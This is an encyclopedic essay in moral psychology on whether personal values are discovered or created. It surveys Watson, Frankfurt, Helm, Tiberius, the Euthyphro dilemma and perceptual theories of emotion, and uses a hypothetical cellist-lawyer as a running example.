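# Whether Personal Values Are Discovered or Created by the Valuer

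## What the question asks

A personal value is something a person treats as mattering in how they live, such as music, a friendship, a religious practice or a reputation for honest dealing. People do not always know what their values are, and philosophers disagree about what happens when they work it out. Some think the person discovers something that was already true, while others think the person makes it true by choosing, by committing to a way of life, or just by caring. On views in between, describing what matters to you partly settles what it is. The disagreement matters in practice because a person who is unsure should look harder before acting if values are there to find, but more looking may only delay the choice if choosing creates them.

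A hypothetical lawyer of forty has played the cello since childhood. She does well at her job and does not dislike it, but she has begun to wonder whether music matters enough to her to leave the law for it. It is not obvious whether she has to find out the answer or decide it.

### Valuing, wanting and preferring

People want many things that they do not value. The philosopher Gary Watson (1975) gives several examples in *Free Agency*. A woman has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither person sees any value in acting on the desire, not even value that other considerations outweigh. People can also see no value in satisfying a lasting desire. A man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work may believe he loses nothing by abstaining. Another man, who chooses celibacy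 as the most fulfilling life for him, may still think that he has given up something good. More commonly, people see some value in what they want, but want it more strongly than they think it deserves.

For Watson, the difference lies in where a want comes from and what part it plays among a person's ends, so knowing what someone wants is not enough to identify it. The lawyer may want to play tonight because she is restless, because a friend praised her last week, or because she thinks playing is worth doing. Upbringing can also leave a person with feelings that closely resemble a value. Watson describes someone who was taught early in life that divorce is wicked and still shrinks from it, despite seeing no justification for staying married. The lawyer's reluctance to leave a respectable profession could be a feeling of this kind, and she could not tell from its strength whether it was.

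Watson took a person's values to be the principles and ends they would say, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admitted that crediting most people with such a coherent plan is something of a fiction. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) reports that he also came to think his early work had conflated valuing something with judging it good. A person can, for example, judge that the Icelandic sagas are great literature without having any emotional stake in them.

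Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, gives a fuller account, on which valuing is a cluster of attitudes. If the lawyer values music, on his account, she believes that it is worthwhile. She is also open to a range of emotions about it, such as disappointment when an orchestra cancels a concert, and she feels those emotions as merited. When she deliberates, she counts facts about music as reasons. For example, she treats a rehearsal at seven as a reason to leave the office at six. Elizabeth Anderson's account, which Adrian Piper discusses in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, is similar. Parents who love their children feel proud when the children achieve something and alarmed when they are in danger.

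Scheffler also describes what it is for something to matter less. He asks his audience to suppose that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their own deaths, and suggests that projects such as cancer research would then become less important to the people working on them. Their reasons for the work would seem weaker, they would be less emotionally invested in it, and they might become less convinced that it was worthwhile. These changes need not occur together. A person whose feelings have weakened but whose beliefs have not changed may be unsure whether the thing still matters to them.

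Kubala disputes one part of Scheffler's account, the claim that valuing something requires believing it has worth. His example is Rafael, who thinks that professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players, and feels frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He does not find these reactions silly. At first he does not notice that he has come to value football, and even when someone points it out, he denies that football is worth anything. A defender of Scheffler could reply that Rafael must believe in football's worth without realising it. But the only evidence for that hidden belief would be his emotions and conduct, so those seem to be what make him value football. The reply does not look strong enough to show that valuing requires the belief.

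Philosophers have not settled on one analysis of valuing. Rossi and colleagues list accounts on which it is a desire, a desire about one's desires, a belief, a form of care or some combination of these. They reject all of them and hold that to value something is to have a sentiment towards it. Still, the accounts have enough in common to say that valuing is the attitude of holding something to matter, which involves caring about it, being open to emotion over it and seeing it as a source of reasons. People who value something usually also believe it has worth, but Rafael's case makes it doubtful that they must.

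Preferring something involves less than valuing it. A preference ranks one option above another, and a traveller can prefer aisle seats without thinking they matter. A ranking also doesn't show why a person holds it. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, assigns each possible outcome a number for its place on a person's preference scale. It then weights those numbers by the outcomes' probabilities to calculate the expected desirability of an action. As Watson observes, this calculation works equally well on any starting numbers. It does not show whether the lawyer ranks a concert above a client dinner because she thinks music is worth more or because she is tired of clients.

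Moral principles apply more widely than personal values. Scheffler said in an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine *3:AM* that if parents have special duties to their children, then all parents have them. The lawyer's love of music, by contrast, does not oblige her colleagues to leave their desks. Personal values are still relevant to morality. Scheffler thinks that a person's valuable projects and relationships give reasons that bear directly on what it is right for them to do. Porter (2011), reviewing Scheffler's *Equality and Tradition*, finds that Scheffler has been concerned throughout his career with the tension between these reasons and the no less powerful ones that come from other people's projects and relationships. If the lawyer has children who depend on her salary, she has reasons of both kinds.

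### Three questions in one

"Discovered or created?" conflates three questions about the lawyer. The question of worth is what makes music valuable for her. The question of timing is whether she valued it before she began to reflect or made any choice. The question of knowledge is how she comes to know that she values it.

A person can discover that she cares about something even if her caring is what gives it worth. Suppose she looks back over ten years and notices that she has repeatedly turned down client dinners to rehearse, that weeks without playing leave her low, and that neither fact has ever struck her as foolish. She learns from her own conduct that she already cared about music, but she doesn't learn why music is worth anything in her life. She may have been responding to a worth that music has anyway. Or music may be worth something in her life only because she cares about it,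 as old tram tickets are worth something to the person who collects them. Harry Frankfurt's account of caring roughly fits the second possibility.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose music has worth that doesn't depend on her, and at forty she is indifferent to it. She takes up the cello on a friend's advice and, by practising, comes to love it. Music already had its worth, but her valuing is new and exists because she decided to take up the cello. How she knows what she values is a separate question. If she settles whether she values music by making up her mind, she may know the answer without consulting any evidence about herself, whether or not music's worth depends on her.

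The worth of an activity can also depend on the person's nature, and not only on the activity itself or the person's judgment of it. Watson points out that people value dining and sex largely because they have appetites, which they did not choose and which operate independently of their judgments. A being that never felt hunger could not fully understand why people value dining. Yet people think that losing these appetites would be a real loss, which is why the thought of living on nourishing but tasteless capsules is depressing.

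A good theory of valuing leaves open the question of what makes things valuable. Scheffler told Marshall that he had tried to explain what it is for someone to value something, and that his account is compatible with a range of views on that question.

### The Euthyphro question

Plato's *Euthyphro* gave the question of worth its classic form. In it, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

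In the translation on the digital library Perseus, Socrates begins by arguing that something is a carried thing because someone carries it, not the other way around. In the same way, a thing is beloved because someone loves it. Euthyphro then agrees that the gods love the holy because it is holy. If being holy were the same as being beloved by the gods, they would love holy things because those things are beloved, which reverses the explanation. So the two properties differ, even if exactly the same things have both.

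The personal version of the question is whether I value something because it is valuable, or it is valuable because I value it. Socrates' argument implies that if music is valuable for the lawyer only because she values it, she cannot offer its value as her reason for valuing it. She needs another reason, such as the sound of the instrument or the company of the other players, or she must value music without a reason. This does not refute the second answer, because the argument depends on Euthyphro agreeing, without being given a reason, that the gods love the holy because it is holy. Someone who thinks that valuing comes first will reject the parallel claim that the lawyer values music because it is valuable.

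The personal version of the question avoids one of Euthyphro's difficulties. He first defines the holy as what is dear to the gods, but the gods quarrel, and an act that pleases Zeus may be hateful to Cronus. The same act would then be both holy and unholy. Music, however, can be valuable for the lawyer and not for her brother without contradiction.

*The Euthyphro Dilemma* (Walden 2015) extends the question to any property and any group of people or gods, and explains why neither answer satisfies. People want morality to be humane, so that it grows out of human nature and lies within human reach. They also want it to be aspirational, so that it amounts to more than their present opinions. Value that depends on our attitudes seems humane but not aspirational, and value that is independent of them seems aspirational but not humane. Similarly, the lawyer wants music's claim on her to be her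 own, but she also wants it to be more than an enthusiasm she has given a grand name.

Walden describes several ways of rejecting the choice between discovery and creation. A philosopher can argue that values independent of our attitudes may still suit human nature, or that values dependent on them still allow for correction. Another can object that a bare "because" has no definite meaning. Many natural-law theorists held that good and bad qualities existed independently of any will, while obligation required an act of binding. Walden's own proposal is that some normative properties result from a process of construction that never ends. For personal values, the most promising approach seems to be to separate the two questions, as the natural-law theorists did. Music's being a fine thing may not depend on the lawyer at all, while its central place in her life may depend on her a good deal.

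The Euthyphro question concerns only worth, so it is not enough to distinguish the main positions. On a detection view, a value is already there, in the person or in the world, before the person recognises it. On a creation view, the person's choosing or valuing makes something a value for them. On a partly-made view, recognising or describing a value also helps determine what it is.

| | What makes music valuable for her? | Did she value it before reflecting or choosing? | How does she know? |
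|---|---|---|---|
| Detection view | Her existing concerns, or the worth of music itself | Yes, if the value lies in her; not necessarily, if it lies in the world | By finding out, from her feelings, her conduct or the music |
| Creation view | Her choosing it or her valuing it | No, if a choice does the work; possibly, if caring does | By making up her mind, or by noticing that she cares |
| Partly-made view | Something already there, together with the way she understands it | In part: a concern existed, but not yet in a definite form | By putting it into words, which also changes it |

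The categories overlap. A view like Frankfurt's is a detection view, because the caring is there before the person recognises it, but it is also a creation view, because the caring confers the worth. Jean-Paul Sartre's view is a purer case of creation, because he holds that choice creates value. A detection view also doesn't have to be realist in Sharon Street's sense, which requires some evaluative truths to hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. A value that lies in a person's existing concerns may depend entirely on attitudes and still be there for the person to find.

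### What every view has to explain

The first test is whether a view allows for error. Watson notes that a desire can colour a person's judgment while it lasts, so that they sincerely call its object worthwhile but think otherwise before and after. The lawyer may be in that state on the morning after a wonderful concert. Rafael makes the opposite error, denying a value that his emotions and conduct show. A view on which a person's sincere verdict always settles what they value cannot allow for either error. The lawyer could also be right that she values music but wrong to think it deserves so much of her life. This error is harder to allow for on creation views, since they hold that her valuing or choosing music is what gives it a claim on her.

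People searching for what matters to them do not usually feel free to accept any answer they like. David Wiggins, whom Walden quotes, wrote that the will "craves objective reasons" and often could not go forward without thinking that it had them. Allen Wood similarly argued that moral inquiry stays open-ended only if there is a gap between our valuing and what makes things valuable. Walden accepts that inquiry is open-ended but denies that this requires such a gap, because a procedure that people must keep carrying out would leave inquiry just as open. The feeling of searching is therefore evidence that any view has to account for. Creation views may be able to do so, but they would have to explain why choosing so often feels like looking.

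Regress and arbitrariness are best discussed together, because avoiding one tends to lead to the other. In his early work, Frankfurt proposed that a person identifies with a desire by wanting it to be the one that moves them. Watson replied that this is only one more desire. The lawyer wants to play, and she wants that desire to move her, but why should she side with the second desire? Appealing to a third raises the same question. Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment ends the series, and Watson objected that stopping there is arbitrary.

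On Watson's alternative, people usually ask which course of action is worth pursuing, and seldom which of their desires should move them to act. They also cannot step back from all their values at once, because they need some values to reject others. This stops the regress, but it may not remove the arbitrariness. If the lawyer's whole outlook came from her upbringing, her inability to step outside it gives her no reason to trust it. Views that locate value in the world can appeal here to the worth of music itself, but they must then explain why that worth should count for so much in her life and so little in the lives of others who hear the same cello.

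## Values found in oneself

A cello suite can mean a great deal to a lawyer and little to her brother, and the simplest explanation is that they already care about different things. On this version of the view that values are discovered, what a person values is a fact about them, much like their temperament. They may discover it late, and they can be wrong about it.

People's own reactions sometimes surprise them. Suppose the lawyer decides that she has outgrown the cello and advertises it for sale. When a buyer arrives, the lawyer finds that she cannot hand it over. If her decisions settled what she valued, she should have stopped valuing the cello when she decided she had outgrown it.

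Resolving to care about something can also fail. In *Freedom of the Heart*, Bennett Helm describes Martin, an executive whose work keeps him from his family for days at a time. His wife tells him how hurt the children are when he misses a school play or a soccer game. He remembers how important his own father was to him and sees that he and his children are losing something, but he feels no great loss. He resolves to spend more time at home and to come to care about what his family cares about. Helm points out that this resolution only gives Martin an intention. He will have to force himself to do things he does not yet care about, and his attitudes will change much later, if they change at all.

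Regret can also suggest that values are discovered. If the lawyer leaves her firm and within a year misses the clients and the arguments, she may say that she was wrong about herself, not that she has changed. Saying she was wrong makes sense only if there was a fact about what she valued when she left.

Some of these experiences are stronger evidence than others. People can misread the inner promptings from which they infer their values, so the scene with the buyer may show only a passing attachment to a familiar object. The lawyer's regret may come from a concern that grew after she left and that she now projects back. Martin's case is harder to explain away, because he has reasons to care, wants to care and still does not. It is good evidence that a present decision does not settle what a person values at that moment, though it doesn't show that his devotion to work was always there, since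 years of long days may have produced it.

### Desire, caring and love

Harry Frankfurt developed the best-known theory of this kind over more than three decades. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) begins with the human ability to step back from one's own desires and respond to them. Small children act on their strongest impulse, but older people can also have higher-order desires, such as wanting a certain desire not to influence what they do. Frankfurt imagines feeling a sudden desire to kill a son he loves. The desire is real, but it revolts him, and he denies that it gives him even a weak reason to act on it. On his view, a person who has a desire still faces the question of whether to accept it as their own, and only a desire they accept gives them a reason.

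Caring about something takes more than accepting a desire for it. Someone with an idle urge to flick away a crumb may be willing to act on it, yet would not mind if it vanished. A person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it. They try to revive the desire if it fades, and they regard neglecting it as a lapse. Caring therefore gives the will a lasting structure, while willingness to act on a desire may concern only the present moment. The lawyer cares about music in this sense if she practises on dull evenings partly because she does not want to stop loving it.

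Marta Szabat quotes an earlier essay in which Frankfurt holds that we learn more about a person's will from what they care about than from what they decide. A decision shows what someone intends their will to be, which may differ from what their will actually is. This view fits Martin well.

For Frankfurt, love is a kind of caring whose object can be a person, a tradition, an ideal or almost anything else. Philip Quinn, reviewing Frankfurt's *The Reasons of Love* (2004), identifies four features of love. The lover wants the good of the beloved for its own sake, would not accept a substitute, takes the beloved's interests as their own, and has no immediate control over their love. People can arrange their lives to make love more or less likely, but they cannot start or stop loving by deciding to.

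Love gives rise to what Frankfurt calls volitional necessity, a limit on what a person can bring themselves to do. His example in *The importance of what we care about* (1982) is Martin Luther, who declared that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to recant but could not bring himself to do it. *The Duty to Truthfulness* (Jeremy Sakovich, 2016) quotes another case from the same essay, in which a mother who is tempted to abandon her child finds that she simply cannot. Frankfurt thinks this is probably because of how she cares about the child and about herself as its mother, not because she recognizes that leaving would be wrong. She need not suppose that every mother in her position would find it impossible. A person may not know they have such a limit until they try to do something they judge appropriate, or even required, and find that they cannot.

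People cannot choose at will what they care about, but this is weaker evidence that they discover their values than it first appears. Richard Moran (2007), in his *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, observes that very little of what people do is under their immediate control. He gets himself to work most days, but not simply by deciding to. Belief is a closer comparison to caring. People cannot believe something at will, but they form and revise their beliefs by reasoning rather than just coming upon them. Caring could be similar. If Martin came to care about his daughter's soccer because he saw more in it, his caring would be partly his own work, even though he could not have produced it on command.

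Frankfurt also defends volitional necessity by arguing that choice would be arbitrary unless people discovered limits to what they can care about. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* rejects this argument and holds that norms can guide people in forming their cares without such limits.

### Discovered love, created worth

Frankfurt holds that people discover what they care about. "The will is a thing as real as any reality outside us," he told his audience, and the truth about it does not depend on what the person thinks or wishes. People can't see their own motives clearly, so they often misjudge what they love. They may also misunderstand the thing they love, or fail to notice that two of their loves conflict. A man who cares about both worldly success and peace of mind may have to learn more about each before he can tell which he loves more.

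He is, however, a creation theorist about worth. Children are valuable to their parents because the parents love them, and that love gives the parents reasons to act. Parents do not usually love their children because they have noticed some exceptional value in them. Importance in general also depends on what people care about. Who wins a baseball batting title is important to a fan who cares about it. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, but only because the Greeks cared about health.

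Frankfurt supports the claim about worth with a regress. A thing is important only if it makes a difference, and that difference must itself be important. To know whether music is important, the lawyer would first have to know whether the difference it makes is important, and so on without end. Frankfurt concludes that judgments of importance must rest on what people care about. The argument shows that importance needs a stopping point, but not that caring is the only one. A realist could stop at the relief of severe pain and say that this difference simply is important, whatever anyone's attitudes. Frankfurt replies that no rational criterion could establish such a claim, but the realist can answer that caring has no deeper justification either.

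If Frankfurt is right, the lawyer has to start with the factual question of what she does care about before she can ask what she should care about, because she has nothing else to base an answer on. Moran agrees that she must start there but denies that this gives the factual question any deeper priority. Scientific inquiry also starts from beliefs that people happen to hold, and it can later overturn them.

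*The Moral, the Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002) raises a related objection, that caring can blind a person to what is really important to them. A lawyer absorbed in her standing at the firm might fail to see that friendship was more important to her. Frankfurt can accommodate this if she also cares about friendship, or about something that depends on it. If she doesn't, he has to appeal to what she would care about if she knew friendship better. He mentions this amendment in a footnote and thinks it harmless, because what someone would care about is still a matter of fact. But the lawyer could not find this fact by examining her present will, and might have to spend time with friends to learn it.

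### Values as patterns

Helm doubts that Frankfurt has described caring correctly. A person can wholeheartedly endorse a desire to help the victims of a distant famine and not really care about them. A housewife of the 1950s may never have asked herself whether she wanted to keep house, yet taken great pride in doing it well. Helm proposes that caring consists largely in a consistent pattern of emotions and desires, so a single emotion is not enough. Someone who cares about a goal fears for it when something threatens it, hopes when success looks likely, feels frustrated at repeated failure, and finds the goal worth pursuing. Frankfurt, by contrast, thinks that feelings often accompany love but are not essential to it.

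Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, also treats values as fairly stable patterns of emotion, desire and judgement. The American Philosophical Association's profile *Valerie Tiberius* (2013) traces this to her view that stable patterns in people's sentiments constitute justifications for them. She builds a theory of well-being on this account of values, writing on the *Books & Papers* page of her website that people's lives go well to the extent that they succeed in what matters to them emotionally, reflectively and over the long term. The values that count are "appropriate" ones, meaning those that suit the person's emotions, motivation and thinking, as Mark Fabian (2023) explains in *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*.

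Because a value has several parts, a person can identify it wrongly by attending to only one of them. Suppose the lawyer sincerely judges that becoming a partner matters to her, but she dreads the work and keeps putting off the application. Her emotions and desires don't support her judgement. She might discover that partnership was never much of a value for her, or she might look for legal work she could care about. She can also revise what counts as success. In an interview for the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Ask a Professor*, Tiberius says that people's standards for fulfilling their values vary and can shift over time. The lawyer could judge her music by how well her quartet plays on Sundays instead of by the standards of a professional career.

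*How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* describes a trade-off in which well-being seems less ideal the more a theory defines it by people's psychology. Tiberius tries to avoid both extremes by appealing to appropriate values, which leave room for improvement while keeping the standard close to the person. But this makes discovery less clear-cut, because the lawyer is now looking partly for what she values and partly for what would suit her, and a half-formed pattern may not determine either.

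### Compulsion and indoctrination

If volitional necessity were only an inability to do otherwise, compulsive hand-washing would be as good a candidate for a value as Luther's faith. Frankfurt answers that compulsions and addictions force people to act against their will, while the power of love is the lover's own. He explains the difference through wholeheartedness, which means having no reservation about one's love and no wish to be rid of it. A compulsive hand-washer who wants to be free of his urge lacks this wholeheartedness, whereas a wholehearted lover cannot even try to stop loving.

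This test works well for compulsions that people resist, but people are often ambivalent about what they love. Frankfurt says that people are "endlessly ambivalent", and for simplicity he stipulates that his lovers never waver. Helm gives an example that this stipulation excludes, a parent who genuinely cares about a child who has rejected him but wishes he didn't care so much. His doubts need not reduce his caring, so a lack of wholeheartedness does not show that a concern is merely a compulsion. Wholeheartedness also does not show that a concern is more than a compulsion, since the man at the sink might come to be proud of his washing without the urge changing in any other way.

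Indoctrination is a harder case for Frankfurt. Suppose a man grew up in a closed sect whose teachers trained every doubt out of him. He is devoted to the sect, cannot imagine leaving and has no wish to. He passes the test of wholeheartedness because the training succeeded. In Watson's example of the person who shrinks from divorce but sees no reason to stay married, the training worked only halfway. The test distinguishes the two people, but seemingly only by how thoroughly they were trained.

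Frankfurt can reasonably reply that nobody chooses their first loves, and that becoming responsible for one's character depends on what one now identifies with, not on how one came to be that way. If an unchosen origin disqualified a value, it would also disqualify the lawyer's love of music, which came from childhood lessons. He can also say that the sect member's love is mistaken if it depends on false beliefs about the leader, since Frankfurt counts loving something under a misconception as an error. But if the man would stay devoted after learning the truth about the leader, Frankfurt has no ground for treating his devotion differently from the lawyer's love of music. That seems right as an account of what the man values, since he does value the sect, but it is much less convincing as an answer to whether the sect deserves his life.

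### Whether caring is enough

Sakovich reports John Cottingham's complaint that Frankfurt leaves only "a depressing tautology", that people care about what they care about. Susan Wolf objects more modestly that some things are more worth caring about than others, and that a person is better off loving those. Frankfurt denied that she had shown any need to add such worth to his account. He may well not need it to describe caring, since people plainly do love worthless things. But he goes beyond description when he says that wholehearted love is the only legitimate authority on what a person should care about.

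Frankfurt's defence of this authority has two parts, one of which concerns what human beings can love at all. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Frankfurt replies that someone with that preference is irrational in his will, because he is ready to make a choice that others could not bring themselves to make. People cannot help caring about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and having some contact with others. This rules out a few monstrous preferences but not more ordinary ones, such as a miser's love of money. Quinn notes that a person can wholeheartedly love terrible things and lead a wicked life. Frankfurt accepts that when people's loves conflict, they may have no option but to separate or fight.

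The other part is an analogy with politics, where legitimate authority comes from the will of the governed. Wholehearted people want to have the loves they obey, so in a sense they consent to them. But on Frankfurt's own account, they cannot help being wholehearted. Consent gives a government authority partly because citizens could have refused it, which wholehearted people could not do. The analogy explains why people do not experience their loves as tyranny, but it gives them little reason to think their loves are right.

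Wholeheartedness may not always be worth having. Moran warns that people can achieve it by caring about less. The lawyer could end her conflict by giving up law or music. She would be more unified, but her life would be narrower. Her ambivalence about her job may be an accurate response to a job that is good in some ways and bad in others. Quinn cites Augustine, whose divided will preceded his conversion and, Quinn thinks, contributed to his later creativity. If the lawyer finds that she loves both music and the law, she has learned something true about herself, but she still has to ask what each is worth.

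## Values found in the world through emotion

The lawyer could learn what the cello is worth by attending to the music instead of to herself. Several philosophers hold the perceptual theory of emotion, which says that emotions present things as valuable, much as sight presents them as coloured. On this theory, when a cello suite moves her, she becomes aware of something good in the music. Frankfurt thinks her love gives music its worth in her life, but on the perceptual theory her love can be a response to worth the music already has, so it can also be mistaken.

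### Emotion and sight

Christine Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, argues for the theory by listing what emotions have in common with sensory experience. Emotions have objects, as when a hiker is afraid of a particular dog. People cannot decide to fear the dog, just as they cannot choose to see snow as orange, although slow breathing may calm a fear that has already begun. Emotions are usually responses to something in the surroundings, and they can represent it correctly or incorrectly. People criticise a fear of harmless spiders, which suggests that the fear presents the spiders as dangerous. Emotions also vary by degree with their objects. In an example Tappolet adapts from C. D. Broad, intense fear may suit a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow.

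Emotions can also persist against a person's judgement, as illusions do. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Sabine Döring (2007), in *Seeing What to Do*, compares this with the fear felt by Fiona, who has studied frogs carefully and knows they are harmless but still sees them as dangerous. If Fiona believed both that frogs were dangerous and that they were not, she would contradict herself. Her fear conflicts with her belief without contradicting it, as the look of the lines conflicts with the measurement. Döring concludes that an emotion, like a perception, makes its content appear true, whether or not the person accepts it.

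Suppose the lawyer goes to hear a cellist. At the end of a phrase he lets the tone fade almost to nothing and swell again, and she feels admiration. She has to hear the phrase first, because an emotion depends on another mental state, such as a perception, a memory or a belief, to supply its object. She did not decide to admire the playing, but while the feeling lasts, the playing seems admirable to her. If she accepts this appearance, she judges that the playing is admirable, without having to infer it from the fact that she feels admiration. Tappolet holds that such a judgement is prima facie justified, meaning justified unless something counts against it. If the lawyer later discovered that the cellist had been miming to an edited recording, she would lose that justification.

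Mark Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, also uses a cellist as an example. He argues that someone who calls Yo-Yo Ma's tone ravishing is describing the sound, not predicting its effect on audiences, and that a listener who has never felt drawn to such a tone is missing one of its qualities. His subject is affect, the experience of things as appealing or repellent. He thinks emotions develop from it.

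Affect also makes people's desires intelligible to them. Johnston imagines having a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, with no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. The urge might move him to act, but he would find his own behaviour baffling, and he argues that endorsing the urge might not make it less baffling. He also describes a lecturer teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time who begins to hear his words as a stranger might overhear them in a bus station. The lecturer still believes that the course is worthwhile but has to force himself to finish. Johnston argues that feeling is normally how people see something good in what they do, and that neither a judgement nor a higher-order desire can replace it.

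Ralph Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, replies that Johnston has not ruled out that rival theories explain all this equally well. The reply seems fair, because the doorknob case shows only that a desire is puzzling when its object has no appeal for the person, not that the appeal belongs to the object.

The comparison with sight also has limits. People call Fiona's fear irrational, but not someone's seeing the two lines as unequal. Alex Grzankowski, in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, argues that fearing a rollercoaster while judging it safe is a kind of inconsistency, in which each state puts rational pressure on the other. Döring thinks the irrationality lies in acting on such an emotion, while Ed Armitage (2025), in *Preparing for the worst*, focuses on the reasoning it influences. Tappolet's explanation is that emotional dispositions are plastic. Rhesus monkeys, for example,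 come to fear snakes only after seeing other monkeys do so. Fiona may be unable to stop her fear today, but she could work on it over time, whereas nobody can retrain their eyes to see the lines as equal.

Plasticity helps explain why people hold emotions to rational standards, but it also makes emotions harder to trust. The lawyer's teachers may have trained her to hear qualities that other people miss, or only to admire what they admired. The man raised in a closed sect is in a worse position. The perceptual theory, unlike Frankfurt's, implies that his devotion is a mistake if the sect does not deserve it, but he would have to discover this partly through feelings the sect had shaped.

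### Which comes first, value or feeling

The comparison with sight does not settle what value is. *From Appropriate Emotions to Values* (Mulligan 1998) begins with several accounts that give emotion a central role. Emotivists hold that evaluations express emotions and are neither true nor false. Dispositionalists identify a thing's value with its tendency to provoke emotions in certain people. Naive realists hold that value exists independently of emotion, though emotion may be one way of knowing about it.

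Realism easily explains error, because people can feel nothing in front of something valuable or admire something that isn't. It has more trouble explaining why the world contains values that match human feelings so well. Johnston considers an evolutionary account in which ancestors who recoiled from waste and rotting carcasses avoided infection and so left more surviving children. Disgust would then have spread even if nothing was disgusting in itself. He replies that the evidence fits equally well with the carcasses being disgusting and the ancestors detecting it. His opponent can say that this extra property adds nothing to the explanation, since avoiding infection already explains survival. Johnston answers that if people believed only in what fundamental explanations require, they would have to give up belief in far more than value.

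The dispositionalist account is simpler. David Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, defines a response-dependent property as the property of having some other property that causes people to respond in a characteristic way. In the most basic version, a joke is funny if something about it makes people laugh, and a performance is admirable if something about it makes people admire it. Tappolet points out that many things cause admiration without being admirable (a skilful fraud may be one).

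Johnston also presents the dispositionalist with a dilemma. If a scene's ethereal beauty is its power to appear ethereally beautiful, the definition includes the property it is meant to define, which Johnston considers incoherent. If its beauty is instead a power to produce a pleasant state of mind, it should make sense to call the scene "beautiful for me", as someone might call hemlock tea pleasantly hallucinogenic for them after finding that it affected nobody else. But people who learn that a scene they think beautiful leaves others unmoved usually either withdraw the judgement or decide that the others have missed something.

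In *What's really disgusting*, Mary Carman argues that Johnston is wrong to rule out dispositionalism. Dispositionalists could repair their view by counting only the responses of suitable people in suitable conditions, but it is hard to say who is suitable without picking out the people who respond to what is really beautiful.

John McDowell and David Wiggins deny that either value or feeling comes first. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), McDowell agrees with J. L. Mackie that ordinary evaluative thought seems to be a sensitivity to aspects of the world. Mackie thought this appearance was false, but McDowell defends it by comparing value to colour. Nobody can explain what redness is without mentioning how red things look, yet a tomato is still red in a dark cupboard, and a shopper under bad lighting can mistake its colour. Similarly, a person may need human feelings to understand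 what beauty is, but the beauty of a particular musical suite is there for any listener to notice or miss. McDowell also recognises that red things cause a certain experience, whereas valuable things merit a certain attitude.

*Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, by Elijah Millgram, puts in verse an objection to comparing values with colours. Anyone can change an object's colour with a coat of paint, because colour depends on the responses the object produces. If values worked the same way, people could in principle change them too. McDowell can reply that changing what people approve of does not change what merits approval. But merit is itself an evaluative notion, so the comparison with colour no longer explains value in simpler terms. *Values vs. secondary qualities*, by Dan López de Sa (2006), finds a related tension between two readings of McDowell, one that vindicates realism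 about value without properly answering Mackie and another that answers Mackie but puts realism at risk.

Wiggins's essay *A Sensible Subjectivism?* develops the idea that value and sentiment are made for each other. According to a Japanese-language summary of the essay, he wants to keep subjectivism while avoiding excessive relativism, and he builds his theory around people's sensitivity to the properties of objects. Humour shows how this could work. People argue about which of the things they laugh at are really funny. In arguing, they learn to notice timing or absurdity, which changes what they laugh at. The category of the funny and the sense of humour thus develop together. The account would be circular as a definition of "funny", but Wiggins does not offer it as one.

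This mutual view avoids the strict choice that Socrates put to Euthyphro, but it still implies that the lawyer detects value. Without human feeling there might be no beautiful suites, but this suite was beautiful before she heard it, and would have been even if she had been indifferent to it. Constructivists, by contrast, derive value from the standpoint of someone who already values things.

### Fitting emotions and good ones

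These theories usually call an emotion "fitting" when it is right about its object. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and admiration is fitting if its object is admirable. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold that to be funny is to merit amusement rather than to cause it, according to a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism*.

People also call emotions appropriate in another sense, when they are morally good to feel. As Vida Yao explains, D'Arms and Jacobson warned in 2000 against judging whether an emotion represents its object accurately directly from whether it is morally good to feel, an error they called the moralistic fallacy. For example, a sexist joke can be funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it. Asking whether a virtuous person would laugh does not settle whether a joke is funny, because virtue may keep that person from laughing.

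If the lawyer learned that the cellist bullied his students, she might think it wrong to applaud him, but it would be a mistake to conclude that his phrasing was any less fine. She could make the same mistake in her own decision. Suppose she longs to play full time but tells herself that music cannot be worth so much because her children depend on her salary. Her duty to them may be an excellent reason to stay at the firm, and even to discourage the longing, but it has no bearing on the worth of music. If she confuses the two, she may conclude that she never valued music much, when in fact she had good reasons not to pursue it.

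### Whether emotions disclose value

Michael Brady objects that people ask for reasons for emotions but not for perceptions. If someone asks the lawyer how she knows that the cellist was wearing black, "I saw him" is normally enough. If they ask why she thinks his playing was admirable and she answers "I admired it", they will want to know what she admired. According to a review of Brady's *Emotional Insight*, he thinks people look for facts that bear on whether an emotion is correct, rather than treating the mere experience of it as a reason for the corresponding belief.

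In his 2016 summary of *Emotional Insight*, Brady gives emotions a different role, arguing that they capture and hold attention and so lead people to search for reasons. This search can produce an understanding of value that people often would not have reached without the emotion. It works only if they have good habits of attention, because someone feeling a strong emotion may look only for evidence that supports it.

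Tappolet accepts that emotions differ from perceptions in this way but denies that this deprives emotions of all authority. A thing's value depends on its other features, as a dog's dangerousness depends on its teeth and temper, so it makes sense to ask which features are responsible. When people disagree, pointing to those features can also work like pointing out of the window to show that it is raining. Döring makes a similar point about amusement. A person can list everything that makes someone's behaviour funny, but a friend need not infer from the list that it is funny and has to find it amusing himself.

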